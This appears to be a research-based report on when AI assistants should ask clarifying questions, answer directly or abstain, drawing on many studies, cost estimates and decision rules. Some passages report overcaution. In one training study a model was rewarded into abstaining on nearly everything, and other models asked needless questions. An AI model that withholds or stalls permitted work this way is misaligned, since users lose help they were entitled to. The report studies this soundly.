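The 79% is uncertain. The most common type of hidden failure was the *walkaway*, in which the user leaves without a resolution or a complaint. A user who got a good answer and closed the window leaves much the same record. The researchers checked that two AI models agreed on the labels, but neither model had users' own reports of whether they were satisfied. Repeated requests are also an unreliable sign of misunderstanding. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) cites a study by Freeman and Beaver of nearly 3,000 interactions with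 a virtual assistant, in which some users restated a request even though the assistant had apparently understood it.

To see how much newer models had improved, Potts and Sudhof had four later models answer 2,000 of the one-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Wandering off the subject, which affected 3.7% of the original answers, disappeared with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Guessing was more persistent, but it still became less common. The share of answers that went ahead without a needed clarification fell from 39.5% to 21.7%, and the share that rested on an unstated assumption fell from 15.8% to 10.0%.

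### Users who change their goal

There is little evidence on how often real users change their minds. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements mid-task, while 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. This suggests that missing information is a more frequent problem than a changed goal, at least in programming. But the figures cover only interruptions, so they exclude users who waited for the result and then asked for something else.

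*On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) compares what developers said they intended to do with what they then typed. In its three groups, 53 to 69% of conversations contained at least one message that did not fit the stated intention, usually starting with the second message. Most often the developers had moved on to questions about the programming language, perhaps because they needed to understand the code they had just received. These questions still serve the original goal, and an assistant would be wrong to treat them as a new one.

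The effect of a real change of mind is easier to measure in an experiment. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a simulated user who added, replaced and withdrew parts of a request before asking for the final answer. Models scored 0.778 on average when they got the final request in a single message and 0.469 when they had to work it out from the changing conversation. In a third version, the user gave the final request at the start and then only confirmed, over the same number of turns, that nothing had changed. Models scored 0.734 in that version, so the extra turns alone explain little of the drop.

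The changes of mind account for only part of the remaining gap of 0.265. In the changing conversation, the user also revealed parts of the request gradually, which lowers accuracy even when nothing is revised. Separating the two effects would require a fourth version, in which the user adds details over the same number of turns and never takes any back.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether telling the model exactly which requirements still apply helps. On a harder set of conversations, this raised its score from 0.367 to 0.549. With the old conversation still in the transcript, the score remained well below the 0.778 the model reached with a single message, much as GPT-4o's did when a user restated everything at the end.

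## Do models notice ambiguity and ask about it?

In the older chat logs, assistants sought or gave clarification in only 2% of their turns, but the logs don't show why. An assistant that writes up the quarter without asking may not have noticed that "the sales summary" could mean two things, or it may have noticed and guessed. If it does ask, it may ask about a minor detail, such as the font. To ask a useful question, an assistant has to notice that the request is ambiguous, choose to ask, and ask about the thing that matters.

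### Noticing without asking

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested separately whether models notice ambiguity and whether they ask about it. It used 1,000 questions that people had typed into Google, taken from the AmbigQA dataset, whose annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each film version. Each of ten models received every question under two conditions. In one, the model only judged whether the question was ambiguous. In the other, it replied freely, and a second model checked whether the reply contained a clarifying question, either alone or with an answer. The table shows the results for seven of the ten models, in percent.

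| | Judged ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Judged ambiguous: clear questions | Asked: ambiguous questions | Asked: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

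All six OpenAI models in the study asked about fewer than 1% of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it. The models do call questions ambiguous far more often than they ask about them, but they recognise ambiguity less well than that conclusion suggests. Qwen2.5-14B called 69.7% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68.2% of the clear ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Even for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet, which did best, the two rates differ by only about 24 percentage points. If GPT-4.1 asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would needlessly ask users about half of the clear ones.

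Models rarely asked for clarification, and when they did, it was not always needed. Claude Haiku and Qwen2.5-14B asked for it slightly more often when a question was clear than when it was ambiguous.

Models asked even less when they also received Wikipedia passages on the subject. Claude Sonnet's rate of asking about ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. The share of ambiguous questions that GPT-4o recognized as ambiguous also fell, from 80.3% to 62.4%. Su and Cardie suspect that models take the passages as a sign that the question has an answer. If the same happens in office work, an assistant that finds a quarterly sales file may be less likely to ask which period the user means, because the file gives it material for an answer.

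These models are old, and the paper is inconsistent about which Claude versions it tested (3.5 in the text, 4.5 in one table). Newer models ask more, at least when they have a tool for asking questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with details missing. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the work, respectively, by which time a wrong assumption could already have affected much of it.

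In one *AM-Bench* (2026) run, OpenAI's GPT-Sol had to filter bank transactions but was not told which company's. It asked for the company's name, where to save the result and what format to use. In another run, the request was complete, and the model finished the task without asking anything. These two runs show that the model can tell an incomplete request from a complete one, but they don't show how often it does.

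### Do the questions come when a mistake is likely?

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) uses recorded games in which a person tells an AI assistant which puzzle pieces to place. Only the person can see the target pattern, and only the assistant can see the 24 similar pieces. If the person asks for "the pink spiral piece" and there are two, the assistant has to ask or guess. The researchers replayed these turns with three models, showing the board as either an image or a written description.

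GPT-5 asked for clarification on 16.7% of turns with images and 23.8% of turns with text. GPT-5.5, a newer model, asked just over a third as often (6.2% and 8.8%), and 30 to 33% of the pieces it placed were still wrong. GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of turns with images and 1.6% of turns with text.

With images, GPT-5 asked more often where errors were more likely. It asked on 22.3% of the turns where GPT-4.1, the assistant in the recordings, had placed the wrong piece, and on 11.1% of those where it had placed the right one (p = 0.020). With text, the rates were 29.4% and 26.5%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.37). The other two models asked too rarely to show a pattern. Even with images, GPT-5 asked nothing on more than three quarters of the turns where GPT-4.1 had placed the wrong piece, though GPT-4.1's errors are only a rough guide to where GPT-5 needed help.

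Part of the problem is that models don't always notice ambiguity. Poelitz and colleagues also had the models state how likely each piece was to be the right one. Errors rose from 0% with the most precise instructions to 77% with the vaguest, and the models' stated uncertainty rose too. Adding look-alike pieces to the board raised errors from 19% to 50% but barely changed stated uncertainty. A model often switched its top choice from the right piece to a look-alike instead of dividing its probability among the similar pieces.

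Models seem to notice vague wording more readily than a precise-sounding phrase that fits two things. "The sales summary", for example, sounds precise, and the ambiguity appears only when the assistant looks at the records and finds figures for both the quarter and the year.

### Asking about the right thing

When programming requests have known gaps, researchers can count how many questions a model should ask. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), nearly all models asked fewer questions than the task needed, and letting them reason first did not raise the number. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more than the others, but many of its questions missed the key ambiguities.

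Agents on long tasks sometimes ask for more information than they need and sometimes for too little. *LHAW* (2026) used a language model to grade agents' questions. It reports that GPT-5.2 asked for more than it needed in 38% of the trials where it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31% of theirs. Across all models, asking for too little was more common when the task failed (48%) than overall (26%), though harder tasks may explain part of the difference.

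A relevant question is still useless if the user doesn't know the answer. The sales manager can say which period she wants, but probably not which database column holds net revenue. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a small model for software work by rewarding questions that affect the result and that a user can realistically answer. The model matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions.

### When the model could not use the answer

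"Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has two right answers: Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. Asking which film the user means is helpful only if the model can name both actors. If it can name neither, the user answers the question and still doesn't find out who voiced the snake, so the model should *abstain*, meaning it says it doesn't know.

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, turn this into a distinction between *world ambiguity*, the number of right answers a question has, and *model ambiguity*, the number of those answers that a given model can supply. Their rule depends on the second number:

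- none: abstain
- one: answer
- two or more: ask

The middle case is debatable. A model that knows only the 2016 film would answer "Scarlett Johansson", and a user who meant the 1967 film would get a wrong answer with no warning. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings a model can recognise but not answer. The model could then at least say which film its answer is about, or look up the other cast.

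Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, give four conditions for a useful question. A direct answer would have been wrong, the question is relevant and the user can answer it, the model could not have got the right answer without the reply, and it has the knowledge to use the reply. (A full rule for asking must also count what the question costs the user.)

Models often lack the facts to answer a question even after it has been clarified. Baan and colleagues gave six models 1,832 AmbigQA questions, first as people had typed them and then with any ambiguity removed, as if the user had already answered a perfect clarifying question. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 59.1% to 68.7%, but Qwen3-8B only improved from 33.1% to 33.7%. Qwen3-8B mostly lacked the facts, so asking the user would not have helped it much. Without being told to, the models asked for clarification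 or abstained on about 3% of the questions.

To choose better, a model has to tell whether a question is ambiguous or it lacks the knowledge to answer. Baan and colleagues had each model write ten answers to the same question, then read them to decide how to respond. The model should reply directly if the answers agree, ask if they address different readings of the question, and abstain if they address the same reading but contradict each other, because it is then probably making things up. Accuracy rose by an average of 18.5 points with the best prompt for each model and a second round of the procedure before the final answer. That figure excludes the questions on which a model abstained, and for the Qwen models most of the gain came from abstaining.

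The models were much worse at deciding when to ask. Depending on the model, 55% to 64% of the questions they chose to clarify were ambiguous, compared with 58.5% of all questions in the test. They also treated some unambiguous questions as ambiguous. For example, when a model's ten answers to a question named different actors for a role, it sometimes attributed the differences to multiple versions of the film, though there was only one.

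In Tang and colleagues' method, the model lists every answer it can generate, then writes a more specific question for each one, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film?" The method counts an answer as known if the model reliably gives it again in response to the specific question, and discards it otherwise. This method did best overall at choosing between answering, asking and abstaining, while the ten-answer method was in most settings little better than always making the same choice. The comparison somewhat favours Tang and colleagues' method, because the test used the same rule of counting known answers to set the correct choices. The method would also count a false answer as known if the model repeated it consistently.

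The manager's assistant can produce either version of the board summary, so it makes sense to ask which period she wants. If the records covered only one quarter, telling her that would be better than asking.

### Why training may favour guessing

Developers commonly train models on people's ratings. Raters rank several possible next replies to a conversation, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this discourages models from asking clarifying questions. Asking whether a sales summary should cover the quarter or the year looks unhelpful next to a finished summary, because the benefit comes in the following turn, which the rater never sees. According to *When and What to Ask* (2026), tests have a similar bias, since most give the model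 a complete question and score only the final answer.

The explanation is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives one example, in which a user wanted code to split a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also removed common words, which the user had not requested. Another first asked about the user's preferences. An AI judge rated the code as more helpful, but the question scored much higher when the score was based on simulated later turns.

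Better evidence comes from *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025), in which Li, Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on requests that arrive in pieces. When they rewarded only correct final answers, the share of unsolvable requests on which the model abstained fell from 23.0% to 17.4%. When they ended a tenth of the training conversations before the last detail and rewarded the model for abstaining in those, the share rose to 68.4%. Rewarding only correct answers can therefore teach a model to guess. The study did not test whether human ratings have the same effect.

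### Scoring a reply by what happens next

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose judging a clarifying question by the answer it leads to. They simulate several users who typed the same words but want different answers, have each one reply to the question, and score the question by the share of users who then get the answer they wanted. Suppose two users ask about the cast of *The Jungle Book*, one meaning the 1967 film and the other the 2016 one. Replying "Scarlett Johansson" satisfies only the second user, so it scores a half. Asking "Which film?" scores 1 if the model can answer for both films, but only a half if it can answer for one. Ties go to the direct answer, so the method discourages questions whose answers the model can't use.

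Llama 3 8B scored 24.8 out of 100 for matching users' answers (F1) when it answered directly. When it always asked a clarifying question, it scored 30.9 after training on conventional ratings and 36.5 after training on simulated later turns. The score on unambiguous questions also rose, from 31.2 to 42.9, so ambiguity does not explain the whole gain. The simulated user had access to the right answer, so its replies may have contained hints, although the researchers removed replies that stated the answer outright.

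Zhang and colleagues also trained models to choose between asking and answering. The models learned to ask better questions but hardly learned when to ask. The Llama 2 model's choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices with the same proportion of questions.

*CollabLLM* looks further ahead. For each possible reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reply earns the average score of these continuations:

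score = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

Length is the amount of text the user has to read and write, λ sets its weight, and another model rates interactivity. Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the untrained model given a simple instruction to ask questions. The trained model's accuracy on hard mathematics problems was 16.5%, compared with 12.5% for the instructed model, and its code passed 13.0% of tests, compared with 11.0%. Without the instruction, the untrained model scored 11.0% in mathematics and 9.3% in coding.

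Then 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three versions. People using the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than people using the untrained one and took 10.4% less time. People using the version with only the instruction took the longest, about 6% longer than with the untrained model, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

The trained model also asked too often. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it sought clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3% before training, but the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90.4% to 72.3%. At these rates, it chooses correctly between asking and answering more often than the untrained model only if more than about a third of the questions are ambiguous.

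### Rewarding restraint

The abstention reward also helped with requests given in pieces. Li and colleagues report that when the pieces came in separate messages, the larger model, Qwen3-8B, reached 75.1% of its single-message score, up from 62.6% before the training. The model also correctly declined to answer 73.4% of unsolvable requests, up from 33.5%. This supports the earlier finding that premature answers do harm, though some of the gain may come from the practice the training gave the model at combining details from several turns.

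Rewarding abstention too often can teach a model to abstain from nearly everything. When half of the small model's training conversations rewarded abstaining, it held back on 92.8% of unsolvable requests. But its score when requests arrived in separate pieces fell to 27.4% of its score with a single message, from 58.8% before any training. A model can also abstain without asking for the detail it needs. In the experiment the next detail arrived anyway, but a manager who reads only "I can't do this yet" still has to work out what is missing.

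*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) presents BACE, a method in which a fixed language model writes both a question and an answer at each turn, and a small trained component picks one. The task comes from shopping conversations in which a customer refers to one of several items. A correct guess adds 1 point, a wrong one subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.1.

BACE averaged 0.940 points. The same language model without training scored 0.486, below the 0.584 for never asking. It asked questions in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the cases that needed at least one. Most of its questions were offers, such as to add an item to the cart. A model trained to imitate the ideal choices scored 0.938, almost as high as BACE. BACE did better mainly in the few cases that needed three or more questions, where it asked the right number and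 found the right item 56.2% of the time, compared with 47.9% for the imitation model.

Over 99% of BACE's choices followed the rule of asking as long as more than one item is possible. The rule works here because the system receives the list of possible items and a question lowers the score only slightly. Guessing between two equally likely items scores 0 on average, while asking first and then answering correctly scores 0.9. In ordinary work, the assistant has no list of what the user might mean, and one reading is often far more likely than the others.

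### The case for guessing

That last point supports a defence of current models. When nine in ten managers mean the quarter, as in the earlier example, guessing serves most of them best, and the tenth can correct the guess. On this view, asking few questions is a sensible response to what most users want.

Tests like AmbigQA may also make guessing look worse than it is. Its annotators searched Wikipedia for every possible reading of a question, without knowing what the person who typed it had meant. One question is about the female singer on "Gimme Shelter", who was Merry Clayton on the recording and Lisa Fischer on the tour. Baan and colleagues pick one reading at random to score the model's answer, so the tour counts as much as the recording, though far more people probably mean the recording. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 59.1% this way and 75.6% when any valid reading counted. Its success with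 real users may lie somewhere between the two.

The results on asking too many questions also support this view. The untrained shopping assistant would have earned more by never asking, and in the writing study, people worked more slowly when the assistant was told to ask questions.

But models also guess when the odds are poor. In the puzzle games, GPT-4.1 asked a question on 3.5% of turns with images, although only 53% of its placements were correct. The defence of guessing also assumes that users will notice a wrong guess. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded turns from these games, with the board hidden from most of them. People who saw only the assistant's original messages would have accepted 78% of the wrong placements and 79% of the right ones.

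Adding an exact description of the chosen piece lowered acceptance of wrong placements to 57% and left acceptance of right ones at 79%. Uncertainty warnings helped further when the researchers put them on turns they knew were wrong. People then accepted 36% of wrong placements and 74% of right ones. When the warnings followed the model's own stated uncertainty, people accepted 50% of wrong placements and 60% of right ones. Compared with the description alone, they caught only a few more errors and rejected many more correct placements.

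An assistant that guesses can therefore make the guess easier to check by stating exactly what it assumed. For the board summary, it could write "This covers July to September only" above the draft.

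## What another turn costs in time, computing and patience

The sales manager can read a note such as "This covers July to September only" at a glance when the assistant puts it above its draft summary. If the assistant asks "Quarter or year?" instead, she gets no summary until she replies. The model has to write the question, she has to notice, read and answer it, and the model then has to process a slightly longer transcript before it starts on the summary.

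### Where the time goes

The longest part of a turn is usually the wait for the user's reply. *ShareChat* (2025) collects chatbot conversations that people shared publicly and records the time of nearly every ChatGPT and Grok message. On average, ChatGPT took 18.4 seconds to reply and Grok 24.6, while their users took 1,580 and 931 seconds (about 26 and 16 minutes). Long breaks pull these averages up. In *Raincheck*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at 102 gaps between messages in the same collection, all from chats with images or other media, and found a median of about 101 seconds. *ServeGen* (2025) reports a similar figure from Alibaba's server logs, where messages in one conversation mostly arrive around 100 seconds apart, including the time the model takes to reply.

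Most of those messages probably followed a full answer, and a short question takes less time to deal with. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, had 53 people find a product by answering yes, no or not sure to questions such as whether "rosewood" was relevant to it. The median answer took 5 seconds and the average 7.1. But these were paid participants already looking at the screen. A manager who has switched to her email won't answer until she looks back. In the *ShareChat* data, users took longer on average to respond to longer replies, but length explained almost none of the variation in response times.

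The model adds little time by comparison. It can write a one-line question quickly unless it reasons at length first. Singh and colleagues estimate from another company's measurements that removing 1,782 tokens saves 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. At that rate, a question and answer totaling 40 tokens would add about 0.03 seconds by lengthening the transcript.

*Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) points out that a model normally sits idle while the user types, and proposes that it use that time to think ahead. For example, an assistant that has just asked which of two periods the user means could fetch the figures for both while it waits.

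### How rereading adds up

Because the model rereads the transcript at every turn, computing costs grow faster than the conversation does. Suppose each turn adds *k* tokens, counting both messages. The model handles k tokens in the first turn, 2k in the second and nk in turn *n*, so the total is

k + 2k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1) / 2

In the real conversations in *ThoughtTrace* (2026), the median user message had 13 tokens and a typical reply had about 561, so k is about 574.

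| Turns | Length of the final transcript | Tokens processed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,722 | 3,444 |
| 10 | 5,740 | 31,570 |
| 20 | 11,480 | 120,540 |
| 50 | 28,700 | 731,850 |

Going from ten turns to twenty nearly quadruples the total. Few conversations get that far, though. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports a median of three exchanges per conversation for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Some very long conversations raise the averages to between 6 and 11.

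A clarifying turn is also much shorter than an ordinary one. Adding a 30-token question and a 10-token answer at the start of a ten-turn conversation raises the total by about 440 tokens, or 1.4%. If the assistant instead writes a full draft about the wrong period and the manager corrects it, the conversation gains an eleventh turn of ordinary length. This raises the total by about 6,300 tokens, or 20%, because the model processes the useless draft again at every later turn.

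### Caching and shorter histories

A provider can avoid much of this repeated work with *prefix caching*, which stores the intermediate results for the beginning of a text and reuses them when another request begins the same way. Each turn begins with the whole transcript so far, so in the ideal case the model processes each token from scratch only once. Ten turns then need 5,740 tokens of new processing instead of 31,570. The model still has to use the earlier text as it writes, and the stored results take up memory while the user is away. If the system discards them before she replies, it has to process the whole transcript again.

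Sending the model less context also saves computing. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* reports that reduced histories, such as one-sentence summaries of old replies, used about an eighth as much context. They also stayed roughly the same length as the chat went on, so the total grows in proportion to the number of turns rather than its square. Quality often held up, but not for every model and method, as described earlier. The same research group trained a filter to decide at each turn whether the model needs its old replies. It kept over 99% of the performance of always including them and used 13% fewer tokens, a much smaller saving than the eightfold reduction suggests.

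The method by Singh and colleagues, which condenses four turns into one exchange, shortened the history by 45% on average in conversations of six or more turns, and by up to 72% in ten-turn ones. Those figures cover only what the main model reads. A second model does the condensing without making the user wait, but it uses tokens too, so the method saves tokens overall only as the conversation gets longer.

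Caching and shortening the transcript partly conflict. Caching requires the beginning of the transcript to stay the same, but shortening rewrites it, so the model has to process the changed text again each time. Condensing the transcript every four turns causes this reprocessing less often than editing it every turn.

### How many questions people will answer

In the product search experiment, people answered an average of 11.4 questions per product, with a median of 7. When asked why they stopped, 77% said they had found the product, 14% said they were tired of answering, and 7% said the questions were irrelevant. About half said they were willing to answer six to ten questions.

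That is close to a best case. After each answer, people saw an updated set of products, so they could tell whether the questions were helping. Users also gave wrong answers 17.3% of the time, but the system used the correct ones anyway. If it had used the wrong answers, the search would sometimes have gone in the wrong direction, and people might have given up sooner.

Web searchers were more selective about which questions they answered. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues gave 89 people search tasks, such as planning a trip to Bellevue, Washington, and showed some of them questions above the results. For the Bellevue trip, a good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" and a poor one was what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York. People clicked on an answer to 63% of the good questions and 26% of the poor ones.

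| Questions shown | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Session length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 67 seconds |
| Only poor ones | 3.00 | 69 seconds |
| Only middling ones | 3.63 | 56 seconds |
| Only good ones | 3.65 | 90 seconds |

People who saw only good questions spent longer than people who saw none, but they also found more of the relevant pages (2.96 on average, compared with 1.86). When a question of varying quality appeared after every search, sessions took over 100 seconds and people were no more satisfied than those who saw no questions. Zou and colleagues do not report any of these differences in satisfaction as statistically significant, so the table is only suggestive.

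In a related laboratory study, *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) also found that good questions help and poor ones do harm. But they found that middling questions do harm too, and suggest that showing no question may be better than showing a middling one. The two studies therefore disagree about middling questions, the kind an assistant is most likely to ask when it is unsure what matters.

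*ECLAIR* (2025), which adds clarifying questions to an Adobe assistant, aims for at least 98% of them to be both necessary and accurate. It also reports that some users type only keywords, as they would in a search engine. For these users, guessing the intention often works better than asking.

### Questions from chat assistants

People seem more patient when the subject matters to them. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had ten people discuss their own symptoms with two versions of a Google assistant. The first version answered immediately and then asked questions, while the second asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight of the ten people preferred the second version, and one said it was more like talking to a doctor.

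A later version answered immediately and put its questions in the middle or at the end of long replies. Only one person in ten answered them directly. Some people had not noticed the questions, and one took them as rhetorical. Asking this way avoids the delay, but the assistant may not get an answer.

Sayres and colleagues then showed the best answer so far in one column and the questions in another, and had 130 people compare this design with an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash chat. People found the version with questions more helpful and better suited to their situation, though conversations with it were longer, averaging 4.5 turns instead of 3.7. When they compared the two directly, they had no clear preference on efficiency or on which they would use next time. Because the two versions also differed in layout, the study cannot show how much the questions contributed.

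Answering questions can also save time later. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment on everyday decisions, people who had answered two questions spent 55 seconds reading each recommendation and 60 seconds judging it, while the others spent 81 seconds on each step. That is about 46 seconds less in total, possibly more than the two questions had taken. Part of that saving came from the less careful checking described earlier, and the people who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group.

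Clarification also takes more time, computing and patience when the assistant needs several questions to get a useful answer. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) tested an assistant that helps health professionals query a database. Of 42 clarification exchanges, 36 settled the matter in one round and four took longer. The other two came at the end of a session, and the user never replied. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), about two thirds of single questions to a simulated user produced nothing usable. Questions about location did worst, with 75 to 87% answered "unknown". If one question in three helps, the assistant needs three questions on average for each useful answer. But the simulated user could only state preferences included in its instructions, while a real person asked about a city might pick one.

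### Chat, voice and a user who has left

In a live chat, a question adds perhaps 10 or 15 seconds if the user is still watching. Going by the times above, a wrong draft takes about two minutes, since the model needs some 20 seconds to write it and the user needs around 100 to read it and object. Asking is much faster than guessing wrong but slower than guessing right. How often the guess is right also matters, and the next section covers that.

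A long wrong answer wastes more time when it is spoken. A reply of 561 tokens is roughly 420 words, which takes nearly three minutes to say at 150 words a minute, and a listener can't skim it. She can interrupt, but only after she has heard enough to notice the mistake. A question adds little delay of its own. The test system in *S1Arena-MM* (2026) waits for half a second of silence before deciding whether to speak, then needs time to decide and to generate the speech. Zamani, Dumais and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Clarifying Questions for Information Retrieval*, consider questions particularly important on voice-only and small-screen devices. A search engine with a full screen can list results for several meanings and let the user choose. A spoken question has to be short, however, because the user can't look back at the options.

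An agent that works by itself faces the opposite problem, because its question may go unanswered for hours. By contrast, 61% of coding agents' calls to other software finished within a second in the logs that Huang and colleagues examined. Suppose the sales manager starts a two-hour report at 5 pm, leaves a few minutes later and returns at 9 am. The table shows when the right report is ready.

| What the agent does | Right report ready |
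|---|---|
| Asks before she leaves | shortly after 7 pm |
| Guesses the right period | 7 pm |
| Writes both versions | 9 pm |
| Stops halfway to ask, and waits | 10 am |
| Guesses the wrong period and starts again when she objects | 11 am |

With any of the first three, the report is ready for her in the morning. Writing both versions doubles the computing but takes none of her time except to choose between them, and it is practical only if there are few possibilities. Stopping halfway to ask saves her just an hour compared with a wrong guess and loses her an hour compared with a right one. Yet in the office tasks described earlier, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked their first question about halfway through the work on average. The best time to ask is in the first few minutes, while she is still at her desk, unless the agent could not have known by then that it needed to.

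## When a question is worth asking

Each question takes the sales manager a little time to answer. A guess can waste much more of her time, but only if it is wrong. The assistant should ask if it expects the answer to save her more time, on average, than the question takes. This is a simple *clarify-or-act policy*, a rule for choosing at each turn between asking and carrying out the task.

### The sales summary in minutes

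In this example, which uses invented figures, the assistant is about to write a quarterly summary, and there is a 20% chance that it won't be what the manager wants. A wrong summary takes 30 minutes of her time, because she has to notice the mistake, explain it, wait, and check a second draft. If the assistant first asks which period she means, she needs 1 minute to answer. Her answer lowers the chance of a wrong summary to 5% rather than zero, because she might also want returned goods left out. The extra turn then adds 2 percentage points to that chance, since models tend to do worse when details arrive late.

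- Acting at once costs 0.20 × 30 = 6 minutes on average.
- Asking first costs 1 + (0.05 + 0.02) × 30 = 3.1 minutes.

So the assistant should ask. The same comparison can be written as a rule:

ask if (chance of error now − chance of error after asking) × loss > cost of the question

Here the left side is (0.20 − 0.07) × 30 = 3.9 minutes and the right side is 1 minute.

The result depends heavily on how much time a mistake wastes. If the manager could correct the summary in 2 minutes, acting would lose 0.4 minutes on average and asking would lose 1.14, so the assistant should act. With the other figures unchanged, the two options are equal when a mistake wastes about 7.7 minutes. An assistant that requires the same confidence for a two-line email as for a board report will therefore ask too often about the email or too rarely about the report.

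The 2 points are a plausible guess. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues on users who change their minds, two harmless clarifications lowered accuracy by 4.43 points. The sharded experiments found much larger losses, though their models often answered before they had the details. In this example, the question would no longer be worth asking if the extra turn lowered accuracy by more than about 12 points.

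### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is how much getting an answer before acting improves the expected outcome. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* traces the idea to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966. Leaving aside the harm of the extra turn, the manager's answer is worth 4.5 minutes because it lowers the expected loss from 6 minutes to 1.5. An answer that removed all doubt would be worth 6 minutes, the most any question can be worth. If the manager is in a meeting and an interruption would take 10 minutes of her time, the assistant should therefore not ask her anything about the summary.

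A question is not worth asking if no answer to it would change what the assistant does. For example, if the board's template has room only for quarterly figures, the assistant does not need to ask the user which period to cover.

In the standard theory, the value of information is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore what they have learned. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for questions that affect only what the assistant knows, not how well it can carry out each action. A chat model doesn't meet that condition, because the question and answer stay in the transcript, and the experiments described earlier suggest that this may make the model do the task less well. The example therefore counts the 2 points as a separate loss.

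### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes a program that used this kind of reasoning: LookOut, a Microsoft program that ran alongside the Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability *p* that they wanted to see their calendar or make an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask, or go ahead.

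Each of these choices has one value if the user wants the service and another if they don't. The expected value of acting is

p × (value of acting if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value of acting if unwanted)

The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. On a graph, each is a straight line, and the best choice changes where the lines cross. Here are some invented values:

| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
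|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Create the appointment | 1 | 0 |

With these values, LookOut should do nothing if *p* is below 25%, ask if *p* is between 25% and 80%, and act if *p* is above 80%. If the user is busy and a question is worth only 0.6 either way, asking is best only when *p* is between 50% and 60%. If a question is worth 0.5, asking is never best.

Horvitz gives examples of how the thresholds change with circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task and less when there is spare room on the screen. A rushed user loses more if the program does nothing. LookOut let users set the values themselves or choose the two thresholds directly. It also timed its offers of help according to the length of the message, because users took longer over long messages before they were ready for help. Horvitz reports no test of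 whether people were better off with these thresholds than with a simpler rule.

The manager has already asked for a summary, so doing nothing is rarely sensible, and only the threshold between asking and acting matters. With a 30-minute loss and the other figures above, the assistant should ask if its chance of error is more than about 10%. With a 2-minute loss, that threshold rises to 57%.

### When to stop

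The assistant can repeat this test after each answer, using the new figures. *Value of Information* (2026) builds a policy this way. At each turn, the assistant estimates the value of every question it might ask and subtracts a fixed penalty per question. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive, and otherwise acts.

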